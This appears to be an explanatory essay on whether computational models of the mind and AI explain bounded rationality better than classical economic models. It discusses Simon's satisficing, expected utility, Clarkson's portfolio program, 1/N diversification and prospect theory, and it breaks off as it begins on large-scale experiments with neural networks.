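# Do computational models of the mind and AI explain bounded rationality better than classical economic models?

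## Bounded rationality, the two kinds of model, and what makes one explanation better

Bounded rationality is choice by agents whose information, time, memory and ability to calculate are limited. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who also helped to found artificial intelligence, introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Economists and cognitive scientists model such choices differently. A classical economic model predicts that a person will pick the option with the highest expected utility, given their beliefs and constraints, but does not describe how the person finds it. A computational model specifies the representations and steps by which a mind or a machine turns information into a choice. Researchers disagree about which kind of model explains bounded rationality better, and part of the disagreement is about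 what an explanation of choice has to do.

### Simon's proposal

The idea of bounded rationality is a little older than the term. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his situation, has a stable ranking of outcomes, and can calculate which of his possible actions leads to the best one. Simon wanted to replace this figure with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing power people actually have. He saw no evidence that anyone does these calculations in a choice of any complexity, though he granted that unconscious thought might be better at them than introspection suggests.

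Simon's main simplification concerns pay-offs. In his example, someone selling a house treats any price of $15,000 or more as acceptable and anything less as unacceptable, although they could in principle rank every possible price. The seller takes the first offer that reaches this threshold, called the aspiration level. The level rises when acceptable offers are easy to find and falls after repeated failure, so a seller who starts too high will usually end up with some acceptable offer. Simon later called this way of choosing "satisficing".

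He used chess to estimate how much work such a rule saves. In the middle of a game, a run of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player who looks only for a clearly winning position, and drops a candidate move after finding a strong reply to it, could examine fewer than 100. This was one person's rough trial with two positions, but the rule would still save a great deal of work even if the figures were wrong by many powers of ten.

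Two decades later, Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* gave separate names to what economists and psychologists each called rational. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is right for a given goal in given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. If the goal is the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements at fixed prices, the substantively rational choice depends only on the prices and requirements. An economist who assumes that shoppers find this diet needs no psychology.

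Suppose a travelling salesman wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. One exists, but there are about 60 quadrillion trips to compare, and a computer checking a billion a second would need nearly two years. Known exact methods are much faster than checking every trip, but the time they need in the worst cases still grows exponentially with the number of cities, which is what makes the problem intractable. A theory of rationality for the salesman therefore has to be about good ways of finding a good route. The route he ends up with depends on his method, so predicting it requires knowing the method.

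### Expected utility, and two ways of living with limits

The classical calculation is short. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with even chances. If utility is simply money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5, and someone who maximises expected utility takes it. But utility might instead be the square root of the money a person ends up with, so that each further euro adds less than the one before. Somebody with €50 would then end up with €40 or €70. Their average utility would be (6.32 + 8.37)/2 = 7.35, against 7.07 for keeping the €50, so they bet. Somebody with only €10 would end up with nothing or €30, an average utility of 2.74 against 3.16 for keeping the €10, so they refuse. Economists call this second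 person risk-averse because they value the bet the same as ending up with €7.50 for certain, although it would leave them with €15 on average.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet three conditions chooses as though maximising such a sum. The person must be able to rank every pair of options without going round in circles. No option may be infinitely better than another. Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order. None of these conditions concerns the time or effort of choosing. Leonard Savage, who did much to build the theory, observed in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to work out the digit to comply, even if the computing cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could take that cost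 into account, but suspected, without being able to prove it, that the attempt would end in paradox.

Economists did not always keep their field so separate from psychology. Simon (1978) began his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, by recalling that Alfred Marshall's *Principles* had introduced economics as a psychological science. In *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, Harrison and Ross (2010) date the separation from about 1870 and follow it up to revealed preference theory, which is concerned only with whether a person's observable choices are consistent with one another.

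Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the separation in 1953. He argued that no theory can be completely realistic, so a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose. His example was an expert billiard player, whose shots one can predict by assuming that he knows the equations of motion and solves them at the table, though nobody believes he does. This is an as-if explanation, which claims only that people behave as if they solved the problem. It works well where practice or competition has pushed behaviour close to the optimum, but it does little to predict how the player will miss.

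Harrison and Ross describe an imaginary case in which the as-if method should predict behaviour better than psychology. An investor must decide how often to trade. She never computes the best rate, but she reacts to brokers' fees, her own losses and what she hears about other people's earnings, and gradually approaches roughly the rate that an economist's model would recommend. A psychologist who followed her for years might predict her trades more exactly. But if every investor reaches about the same rate in her own way, the economist will better predict how investors behave as a group, and how newcomers whom nobody has studied will behave. This depends on people's errors shrinking with experience and not all being in the same direction, which Harrison and Ross warn against assuming in advance.

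The other classical response, which economists call optimisation under constraints, treats people's limits as part of the problem they are solving. George Stigler proposed in 1961 that buyers keep looking for a better offer until the expected gain from one more inquiry falls below its cost. On this account, a badly informed buyer may still have bought the right amount of information. Rational inattention, a later, related theory, holds that people choose how much information to take in by weighing its benefit against its cost.

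Simon had worked through a problem of this kind in the appendix to his 1955 paper, and a small version shows what the method requires. Suppose a house seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and must take whatever comes on the last day. The seller has to work backwards from the last day, which is worth $16,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse $14,000. That makes the second day worth (16,000 + 16,000 + 18,000)/3, or about $16,667, so on the first day the seller should accept only $18,000. In general, the right acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing.

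To apply this rule, the seller needs to know the probability of every possible offer on every future day. Adding the limit has made the problem harder, because a seller who was supposed to be short of information and computing power now needs more of both. Simon's own seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, without using probabilities.

The two sellers can look alike, since both will often lower their price as time passes. But if the first offers are low, a seller who knows the probabilities learns nothing from them and keeps to the schedule, while a seller with an aspiration level lowers the price in response. An economist can reply that the first seller was unsure of the probabilities and learned from the offers, and with suitable starting beliefs that account will also fit. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether such changes to the model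 explain the behaviour or only fit it.

### Thinking as computation

The procedural view rests on the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is information processing. On this theory, a mind holds representations, such as a price or a position on a chessboard, and transforms them step by step according to rules. Simon thought that people and computers share the same basic operations, in that both can recognise, store, copy, compare and output symbols. He also thought that people, like the computers of his day, do one thing at a time, only much more slowly. One can drop this last assumption, as builders of neural networks do, and keep the rest. The theory does not require neurons to resemble transistors. It adds to the study of choice the idea that deciding takes some number of steps, and that two procedures for the same problem may take very different numbers of them.

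Researchers have built three kinds of model on this view. Some write a program that copies the steps a particular person takes, as G. P. E. Clarkson did in the early 1960s with an investment officer. Others work out which procedure would make the best use of limited time and computation, then check whether people follow it, an approach called resource-rational analysis. A third group fits a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable weights, to a large record of choices. Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that a network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range if it has enough units. Such a network can therefore pick up regularities that no theorist has thought of.

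Fitted networks are hard to group with these models because their internal steps need not match anyone's mental steps. A network could predict people's choices almost perfectly without helping its builders understand how people make them. Fitted networks are most useful for estimating how predictable the choices are.

### The argument for computational models

The case that computational models explain bounded rationality better runs through four premises.

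1. Rationality is limited because finding the best option takes computation that people cannot afford.
2. Classical models leave that computation out, or hide it in a free parameter, a number that the modeller adjusts until the model fits.
3. A model that states the procedure and its cost predicts which errors people make, when they make them, and how long they take to decide.
4. A model that does this while ruling out more behaviour explains better.

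The first premise is true of only some limits. It fits problems such as chess, where all the information is on the board but players still cannot calculate the answer. It does not fit a seller who has never heard of a certain buyer, or a firm that needs to know what a competitor has not yet decided, because more computing power would not supply the missing information.

The person who would settle for €7.50 also illustrates the second. An economist who sees only that figure infers a square-root utility function and reports a degree of risk aversion. But perhaps the person found the sum confusing and named a low figure to be safe. If so, the parameter also reflects that confusion. The model fits this choice either way, but its predictions would go wrong if the economist applied the same parameter to a bet with easier arithmetic. The question's premise describes the textbook model better than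 it describes the economics profession. Harrison and Ross would object to applying the word "classical" to all of economics because, they point out, the best models of how people discount the future already include some variables for mental processing.

An old experiment illustrates the kind of prediction described in the third premise. Experimenters present a random series in which 70% of the symbols are of one kind and 30% of another, and they pay people for each correct guess of the next symbol. Always guessing the more common symbol would be right 70% of the time, but Simon reports that people almost never do this. The only exceptions he knew of were expert game theorists. Most people look for a pattern and guess each symbol about as often as it appears, so they are right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model of someone looking for a pattern accounts for the size of the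 error as well as its existence, although this explanation came after the fact. In the same paper, Simon concedes that most people choose consistently with expected utility theory when gambles are simple and transparent enough. With even slightly less simple gambles, their choices no longer fit the theory.

The fourth premise is about explanation in general, and it does not necessarily favour computational models. An expected utility model with one parameter rules out a great deal of behaviour, while a neural network rules out almost none before training. If ruling out more behaviour makes an explanation better, modellers need to show that their programs and resource-rational models do this too, since a modeller who can freely choose the procedures and costs can also fit almost anything.

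### Do only choices count?

Some economists reject the terms of this comparison. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue against neuroeconomics, the use of brain measurements to study economic choice, but their reasoning extends to most evidence about how people decide. They write that "the testable implications of a theory are its content" (quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, 2015, in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*). Because economic data are records of choices, they argue, a theory inspired by psychology adds something only if it predicts new choices, which can then be used to test it.

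Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, identify three claims in the essay and reject them all: that only choices may test an economic theory, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. Other sciences keep acquiring new kinds of evidence, as biologists did with the microscope, and they see no reason to exempt economics. They also argue that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices.

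Noahpinion uses an example from finance against the essay. Stock market returns are slightly predictable over long periods. Either investors' appetite for risk changes over time, or their expectations are not rational. In the standard equation, the price is the expected product of one term for preferences and another for pay-offs, so economists cannot tell from prices alone which of the two has changed. They might be able to tell by asking investors what they expect. If the answers also help to forecast prices, using the survey is justified by the economist's own standard.

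*The case for mindful economics* is Camerer's reply to Gul and Pesendorfer's essay in the same volume. Gul and Pesendorfer define economics as limited to choice data, and Camerer sees no use in debating a definition. They also argue that preferences, beliefs and constraints are flexible enough to describe whatever psychologists find. Camerer partly agrees, but thinks that translating the findings into those terms becomes clumsy at some point. He draws an analogy with the theory of the firm. Until the 1970s economists treated a firm as a function that turns labour and capital into output, which is still a useful simplification for deriving a supply curve. Then they began to study the contracts between its owners, managers and workers. Camerer wants economists to study what happens inside a person in the same way. He also complains that there are too many theories. About a dozen explain why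 people avoid bets with unknown odds, and evidence about the mechanism could rule some of them out.

Gul and Pesendorfer wrote that their opponents could not point to a single choice parameter observed through brain imaging. Camerer offers one. He and his colleagues estimated from people's choices how strongly they disliked unknown odds, and found that those with a weaker dislike showed less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eye. Extending the trend to zero activity gave a forecast of 0.85 for the parameter in patients with damage there. The patients' choices later gave 0.82. The forecast was strikingly close for a new group of people, though it covers one parameter in one study. It is also an odd counterexample, because the researchers checked it against choices, which is the kind of evidence Gul and Pesendorfer allow. Ten years after their essay, Noahpinion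 rejected its logic but could name hardly any successful contributions from neuroscience to economics. It judged that psychology had done somewhat better, mostly by suggesting constraints such as limited attention.

This dispute matters less for computational models than the titles suggest. Errors are mostly choices, so a model that predicts which wrong option people will take when a problem gets harder has passed a test that even a strict revealed-preference economist accepts. The same economist would not accept evidence from decision times, eye movements or spoken reports. That evidence is most useful when two models agree about every choice observed so far but disagree about the next one, as with the two house sellers before the run of low offers.

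### Five tests

A raw error rate is a poor basis for comparing models, because some behaviour is unpredictable from the data at hand. A person who values the same lottery at €7 on Monday and €9 on Friday will defeat every model whose only input is the lottery. Completeness, a measure that Liang developed with Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, corrects for this by giving the share of the achievable reduction in error that a model achieves:

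Completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best possible error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as predicting that people value every lottery at its average pay-off. An experimenter with many answers to each question can estimate the best possible error by predicting the average answer to each. With too few answers, the experimenter can use a flexible algorithm's error instead. Suppose the baseline's error is 0.10, the model's is 0.04 and the best possible is 0.02. Completeness is then (0.10 − 0.04)/(0.10 − 0.02) = 0.06/0.08, or 75%. If the algorithm has had too little data to learn from, the score overstates the model's completeness. According to Liang, economic models are nearly complete at predicting how people value lotteries with two known outcomes, but fall well short of machine learning when the probabilities are unknown.

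A model can also score well because it could have fitted any behaviour. Restrictiveness measures how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out. Researchers generate random patterns of behaviour, fit the model to each one as closely as possible, and divide its average error by that of a rigid baseline. A score of 0 means that the model can reproduce any pattern, and 1 means that it does no better than the baseline. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's equation for risky choice, treats outcomes as gains or losses and assumes that people distort probabilities. It scores only 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries, so its close fit to how people value those lotteries is weak evidence that it has the right structure. The equation rules out more when lotteries have more outcomes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence. An extra parameter can raise completeness and lower restrictiveness but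 never the reverse, so a modeller who adds one has to show that the gain in completeness justifies the loss of restrictiveness.

Portability is how well a model fitted in one setting predicts behaviour in another. Liang describes a study that trained models of risky choice on one data set and tested them on another. Flexible algorithms predicted better than economic models within a data set but worse across data sets. The economic models did better exactly when the new data contained different lotteries and the algorithms had to extrapolate.

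Those three scores require only data on choices, or on valuations that stand in for them. Testing whether a model fits the process of choosing also requires evidence such as how long people took, what they looked at and in what order, and what they said while thinking aloud. A model may predict the right choice through steps that nobody takes, and only this kind of evidence can reveal that while the task stays the same. Classical models usually make no claims about the process, so they cannot fail this test. Gul and Pesendorfer and their critics disagree about whether that counts in the models' favour.

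The last test is whether a model predicts how choices change when the task changes. An experimenter fits the model to one version of a task, then adds options, shortens the time or rearranges the information, and compares the new choices with predictions fixed beforehand. This test differs from portability, which is success on new problems of a familiar kind, because the experimenter picks a change that should affect one procedure but not another. Classical models can also pass if the economist has said in advance which cost or constraint the change will alter, and by how much.

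## Choosing a portfolio: a program that imitated a trust officer

An investor with a sum of money and a list of shares has to decide how much to put into each. The economist Harry Markowitz gave the classical answer in 1952. In his model, investors care about only two features of a portfolio: the return they expect from it and the variance of that return, which measures how widely it swings around its average. They choose the holdings that make

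expected return − (γ/2) × variance

as large as possible, where γ stands for how much the investor dislikes risk. This is the same as maximising expected utility if returns follow a bell curve and the utility function has a particular (exponential) shape. For many shares at once, the solution is

x = (1/γ) · Σ⁻¹ · μ

Here x is the list of amounts to invest and μ is the list of expected returns above what a safe investment pays. Σ is a table of the variance of each share and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two move together. Other things being equal, the formula puts more money into shares with high expected returns and into shares that tend to rise when the others fall.

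To apply mean-variance analysis to 25 shares, an investor needs 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. For 50 shares, the investor needs 1,325 numbers. Nobody can observe these directly, so investors estimate them from past returns. The calculation is tractable. In the early 1960s, a problem with 100 shares could take a large computer half an hour, but today it takes a moment.

### Clarkson's program

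Around 1960 G. P. E. Clarkson, a researcher at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Simon taught, studied how one investment officer chose shares for clients. The officer worked in the trust department of a medium-sized bank, which managed the clients' money. Clarkson read the files on past accounts, interviewed the officer and had him think aloud as he made decisions. He then wrote a computer program that followed the officer's reasoning in order.

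The program first uses facts such as the client's age, income and tax position to set a goal for the account, which can be growth, income or a mixture of the two. It then searches a list of companies that the bank already considers sound, and the goal determines which industries it searches first. Within an industry, it checks one company at a time against a series of pass-or-fail tests, such as whether earnings have grown fast enough, whether the dividend is high enough, and whether the price is reasonable by the standard of recent years. When a company passes, the program calculates how many shares to buy and moves on to another industry, until the money runs out.

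The program spreads risk only by moving from one industry to the next, without anything like the table of covariances. It also never weighs one merit against another, so it rejects a company that fails the dividend test even if the company is growing very fast. In Markowitz's formula, by contrast, a high enough expected return can make up for almost any other defect. The program is an example of what Simon called satisficing, with several aspiration levels instead of one.

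Clarkson ran the program on four accounts that the officer handled in 1960 and compared its purchases with the officer's. For a growth account with $22,000 to invest, the program and the officer both chose Dow Chemical, IBM, Merck and Owens-Corning Fiberglas. They differed on the fifth company and on the number of Merck shares. Across the four accounts, the program picked about four in five of the companies the officer picked. Clarkson also tried cruder rules, including random selection, and they matched the officer less well.

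How impressive this is depends on the benchmark. Suppose the officer buys five companies from an approved list of 80. Five random draws from that list would match about 0.3 of his purchases on average, so four matches would be very unlikely by chance. But if anyone who knew that the client wanted growth could cut the list to ten obvious candidates, random draws from those ten would match 2.5 purchases on average, and only the matches beyond that could be credited to the program's elaborate tests. A mean-variance portfolio calculated from the officer's own forecasts would be a more informative benchmark, because it would compare his procedure with the classical model instead of with chance.

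### Prices to the cent

Richard Cyert and James March, colleagues of Simon, tested a similar program on a larger number of decisions. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) they modelled how one department of a large store set its prices. For ordinary goods, the program divides the cost of an item by 0.6 and rounds the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that costs the store $6 comes to $10 and is priced at $9.95. To clear unsold stock, the program cuts the price by a third and rounds down to the next price ending in 85 cents, which is $5.85 for the same item.

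Cyert and March counted a prediction as correct only if it was right to the cent.

| Type of price | Prices predicted | Exactly right | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 197 | 188 | 95% |
| Special sale | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| Markdown | 159 | 140 | 88% |

An economist can give an as-if explanation of the main rule. A firm that maximises profit adds a bigger margin when its customers are less sensitive to price, and dividing cost by 0.6 gives the profit-maximising price if a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by 2.5%. The store therefore behaves as if it had measured demand and found that figure. But if customers become less sensitive to the price of one item, the profit-maximising price rises, while the program's price stays the same until somebody in the store changes the rule. The program, however, uses 0.6 only because the store did, and it doesn't explain why the store used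 that number.

This is a general difficulty with hand-written rules. A modeller who assumes that people choose optimally can derive their decision rules from their goals. Sterman (1986), in *Testing Behavioral Simulation Models by Direct Experiment*, pointed out that a modeller who drops this assumption needs evidence to confirm each rule. He thought that ordinary social-science methods could supply this evidence for small organisations but not for whole industries. With enough hand-written rules, a programmer could also reproduce almost anyone's past choices. The best defence against this charge is that Clarkson, like Cyert and March, checked his program against actual decisions, of which there were hundreds in the pricing study.

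The objection that each program describes a single case is harder to answer, and Simon conceded it in his Nobel lecture. He said that case studies of decisions in organisations agreed almost uniformly with the general picture of bounded rationality, but that nobody yet knew how to use them for a formal test. Procedures differed between organisations, and between situations within the same organisation. He thought that programs like Clarkson's came closest to a method for deriving theory from such cases. Still, a program that fits one officer does little to help predict the decisions of an officer at another bank, whereas the classical model at least offers the same formula for both.

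### Can people report how they think?

Clarkson's method also assumes that the officer's account of his reasoning is roughly true. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave strong reasons to doubt such accounts. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

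Allen Newell and Simon had meanwhile developed a method called protocol analysis. They gave people puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5, and recorded what the solvers said as they worked. Early on, a person may say that T must be zero, because 5 and 5 make 10. Newell and Simon treated this remark as a sign that the person had just worked on the right-hand column and now had T = 0 in memory, not as the person's theory of their own mind. A program that models this person should reach the same result from the same column at about the same point.

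Simon and K. Anders Ericsson later argued that such reports are trustworthy when people voice what they are attending to during a task, but much less so when somebody asks afterwards for reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson had done. This distinction is sensible, but it supports only part of Clarkson's evidence, because he used interviews and past files as well as thinking aloud. Any protocol would also miss position effects like the one with the stockings, since people do not attend to them. Still, Clarkson needed the officer's words mainly to find candidate rules, and if the officer had misdescribed his own tests, the program should have bought the wrong shares.

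### Splitting the money equally

Even a perfect copy of the officer's decisions would not show whether his method was good. A classical economist could accept Clarkson's program as accurate and still regard the method as a set of mistakes, or at best as shortcuts a busy man has to take. Research on a much cruder rule makes that view harder to defend.

The 1/N rule divides money equally among the N available investments, using no data on returns. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, trace a version to a fourth-century rabbi, who advised putting a third of one's wealth into land and a third into merchandise, and keeping a third at hand. Some modern savers do something similar with the funds in their pension plans.

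DeMiguel and his co-authors compared dividing money equally among the available assets with fourteen more sophisticated models, using seven sets of monthly returns. For each month, they estimated a model's inputs from the previous 120 months, calculated the portfolio it recommended, and recorded that portfolio's return in the following month. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. They also calculated the Sharpe ratio each portfolio would have had if an investor had known the averages and covariances for the whole period in advance.

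| Investments | Mean-variance with hindsight | Mean-variance in practice | Equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with four market-wide portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Optimisation would greatly benefit an investor who knew the right inputs. With estimated inputs, Markowitz's plain formula did worse than the equal split in all these cases. Most of the other thirteen models were attempts to repair it, and none consistently did better than the equal split. The final version of the study is *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009).

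A small example from the 2006 version shows what goes wrong. Two shares each have a true expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and they move almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The right answer is to put half the money in each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first share's return as 9%. For two equally risky shares with correlation ρ, the formula gives the first share the fraction

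(μ₁ − ρμ₂) / [(1 − ρ)(μ₁ + μ₂)] = (0.09 − 0.0792) / (0.01 × 0.17) = 6.35

The investor should therefore put 635% of their wealth into the first share, and pay for it by borrowing and selling an amount of the second share worth 535% of their wealth. The split is this extreme because the shares are near-duplicates, so a one-point difference counts as an almost riskless profit in the formula. If the two shares were uncorrelated, the same mistake would shift the split only to 53% and 47%. The results were more extreme on real data, where the recommended short sale of a single industry was at one point worth nearly 38,000 times the investor's wealth.

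### Why it can help to ignore data

An error of one percentage point in estimating a share's expected return is small. If the share's annual return has a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over ten years will typically miss the true expected return by 20/√10, or 6.3 points. The investor would need 400 years of data to reduce the typical error to one point.

Statisticians describe the problem by splitting a method's expected squared error into two parts, apart from noise that no method can remove:

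expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is an estimate's average error over many fresh samples. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. Suppose two shares have true expected returns of 7% and 9%, and an investor assumes 8% for both. The assumption is off by one percentage point for each share, so its squared error is 1, and its variance is zero because it doesn't depend on the data. The ten-year average has no bias, but its variance is 6.3², or about 40, so the investor who ignores the record makes a much smaller error on average.

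DeMiguel and colleagues derived a condition of the same form for whole portfolios. Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, E that of the equal split, and M the number of months of data. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, the equal split does better on average when

S² − E² < N/M

The left side is the loss from bias, which is what the investor gives up by splitting equally when another split is better. The right side is the loss from variance. It rises with the number of investments, because each adds a number to estimate, and falls as data accumulate. If S is 0.15 and E is 0.12, the loss from bias is 0.0225 − 0.0144 = 0.0081. With 25 investments and 120 months of data, the loss from variance is 25/120 = 0.208, about 26 times as large. Optimisation would start to do better than an equal split after 25/0.0081, or about 3,090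 months, which is more than 250 years.

They calculated that when the covariances are also unknown, as they are in practice, an investor would need more than 3,000 months of data for 25 US investments and more than 6,000 for 50. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reached similar figures with a different method. They also explain why the equal split can have so little bias. If one common influence drives the expected returns of all shares, and their separate risks cancel out in a large portfolio, then an equal split approaches the best portfolio as the number of shares grows. Real markets meet these conditions only roughly.

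### In defence of optimisation

Defenders of optimisation mostly accept this arithmetic and blame the inputs. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, had already warned that the method magnifies errors and can do worse than equal weighting. He still thought it used information more efficiently than many ad hoc methods and was better at meeting a client's constraints, which was the trust officer's job. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argued that equal weighting appears to succeed because expected returns are estimated from short, rolling samples, which often produce implausible figures. When they used longer samples, or even made up plausible figures, optimised portfolios beat equal weighting.

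Their result supports optimising, but it hardly contradicts the bias-variance argument. Someone who replaces last decade's average return with a made-up but plausible figure is also ignoring data to avoid variance, though they still use the data on risk. DeMiguel and his co-authors also found that portfolios that ignored expected returns, kept the covariances and limited or banned short sales were among the strongest competitors to 1/N, and on average ranked slightly above it by Sharpe ratio.

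An investor may also know something that past returns do not show. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that even modest forecasting ability makes the mean-variance approach well worth using. A longer list of investments gives a investor with that ability more chances to use it, but leaves one who only extrapolates from past returns with more estimates that could be wrong.

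Optimising strategies do slightly better in newer data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again no strategy beat the equal split on every dataset, but more strategies beat it on at least one. After trading costs, the plain mean-variance portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for the equal split on one set of US portfolios, but 0.06 against 0.22 on US industries. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) also notes that the differences between mean-variance portfolios and the equal split in the original study were statistically insignificant. The evidence therefore shows that optimisers struggle to beat 1/N reliably, but not that 1/N is the better rule.

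### Heuristics as more than a saving of effort

One of the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's main examples of a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information, is 1/N. He argues that under uncertainty a heuristic can be more accurate as well as easier, because of the variance it avoids. The usual view is that people who use heuristics accept lower accuracy in return for less effort. Whether a heuristic is more accurate depends on how predictable the environment is, how many options there are and how much data one has. Gigerenzer calls a good match between rule and environment ecological rationality.

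His best-known evidence concerns a rule called take-the-best. A person using it to judge which of two cities is larger first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is a national capital. If that clue separates the cities, the person decides on it alone, and otherwise goes on to the next clue. In 1999 Gigerenzer, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 sets of real-world data. Regression was better at fitting data it had already seen, by 77% to 75%, but take-the-best did better on new cases, by 71% to 68%.

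This view conflicts with both the usual form of resource-rational analysis and classical models that treat simple rules as a result of the effort of calculation. Both would attribute the equal split to the effort of computing, so an investor who uses it should stop once computing becomes effortless. On Gigerenzer's account, another few centuries of data should make a difference, but a faster computer should not. The portfolio results support him here, since every model in the comparison had all the computing it needed. They also weaken the argument that rationality is limited because computation takes effort, since the investor in this case lacks data.

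Giving information less weight can be a better response to that lack than discarding it. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that simple rules that discard information can be understood as extreme cases of a statistical method that starts with a prior belief and adjusts it to the data. The heuristic corresponds to a prior so strong that some of the information has no effect, and ordinary regression corresponds to having no prior. Intermediate versions, which gave the information reduced weight, predicted best. Similarly, Yuan and Zhou found that a blend of 1/N and an estimated portfolio beat 1/N alone when the number of investments was small relative to the data. A classical economist can therefore say that the true optimum takes uncertainty about the inputs into account, and that Markowitz's formula failed because investors treated their estimates as facts. But the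 Bayesian models in the 2006 comparison were built to account for that uncertainty, and they still relied too heavily on past average returns.

People may not split money equally for Gigerenzer's reason. Markowitz said he had divided his retirement contributions evenly between shares and bonds to avoid future regret. If savers were responding to the difficulty of estimation, they should rely more on the equal split as the number of funds grows, because the error from variance grows too. But a study of pension savers by Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang, which DeMiguel and colleagues cite, found that although savers tended to divide their contributions evenly among the funds they used, the tendency was weaker among those who used more funds.

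## Choosing between gambles: theories learned by neural networks

Investors have to estimate their chances from past returns, but in most laboratory studies of risky choice, the experimenter tells people the chances. People might choose, for example, between $6 for certain and a 5% chance of $100. Their choices still depart from expected utility theory in regular ways, and missing data cannot explain much of this. The best-known mathematical description of these departures is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

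### One gamble, three valuations

Prospect theory adds a second curve to the expected utility formula:

V = π(p₁)·u(x₁) + π(p₂)·u(x₂) + … + π(pₙ)·u(xₙ)

Each x is now a gain or a loss, usually relative to what the person already has, instead of a level of wealth. The curve u gives the subjective value of that change, and π turns a stated probability into the weight it carries in the decision. Liang gives common formulas for both. For gains, u(x) = x^α, and for probabilities

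π(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With α = 0.88, γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, all within the usual range, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.12. The cash value of a 5% chance of $100 then differs greatly between the three theories.

| Theory | Calculation | Worth the same as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 0.05 × 100 | $5.00 for certain |
| Expected utility | 0.05 × 100^0.88 = 2.88 | $3.32 for certain |
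| Prospect theory | 0.12 × 100^0.88 = 6.92 | $9.01 for certain |

Someone who follows either of the first two theories takes the $6, while someone who follows prospect theory takes the gamble. If the chance of winning $100 rises to 95%, the weight is only 0.82 and the gamble is worth about $80. People who weigh probabilities along this curve overpay for long shots and undervalue near-certainties.

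Losses count roughly twice as much as gains. In the earlier bet, which wins €20 or loses €10 with even chances, the gain has a value of 20^0.88 = 14.0. The loss has a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88 = −17.1, where 2.25 is Tversky and Kahneman's later estimate of the extra weight on losses. A person with these curves refuses the bet however rich they are, whereas the expected utility maximiser with €50 accepted it.

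The equation can give a higher value to a gamble that is plainly worse. It gives a 10% chance of $100 a weight of 0.18, but if that is split into a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, the two weights add up to 0.24. Economists say that the better gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely to do so for some amounts. Kahneman and Tversky first dealt with this problem by assuming that people notice and discard dominated gambles before valuing the rest. In 1992 they changed the equation, and their cumulative prospect theory prevents the problem by weighting outcomes according to their rank.

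### Letting the data draw the curves

Theorists had always proposed the formulas for u and π themselves, and influential papers tested them on a few dozen problems. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues had online workers choose between gambles in 9,831 different problems, compared with fewer than 300 in the largest earlier data set.

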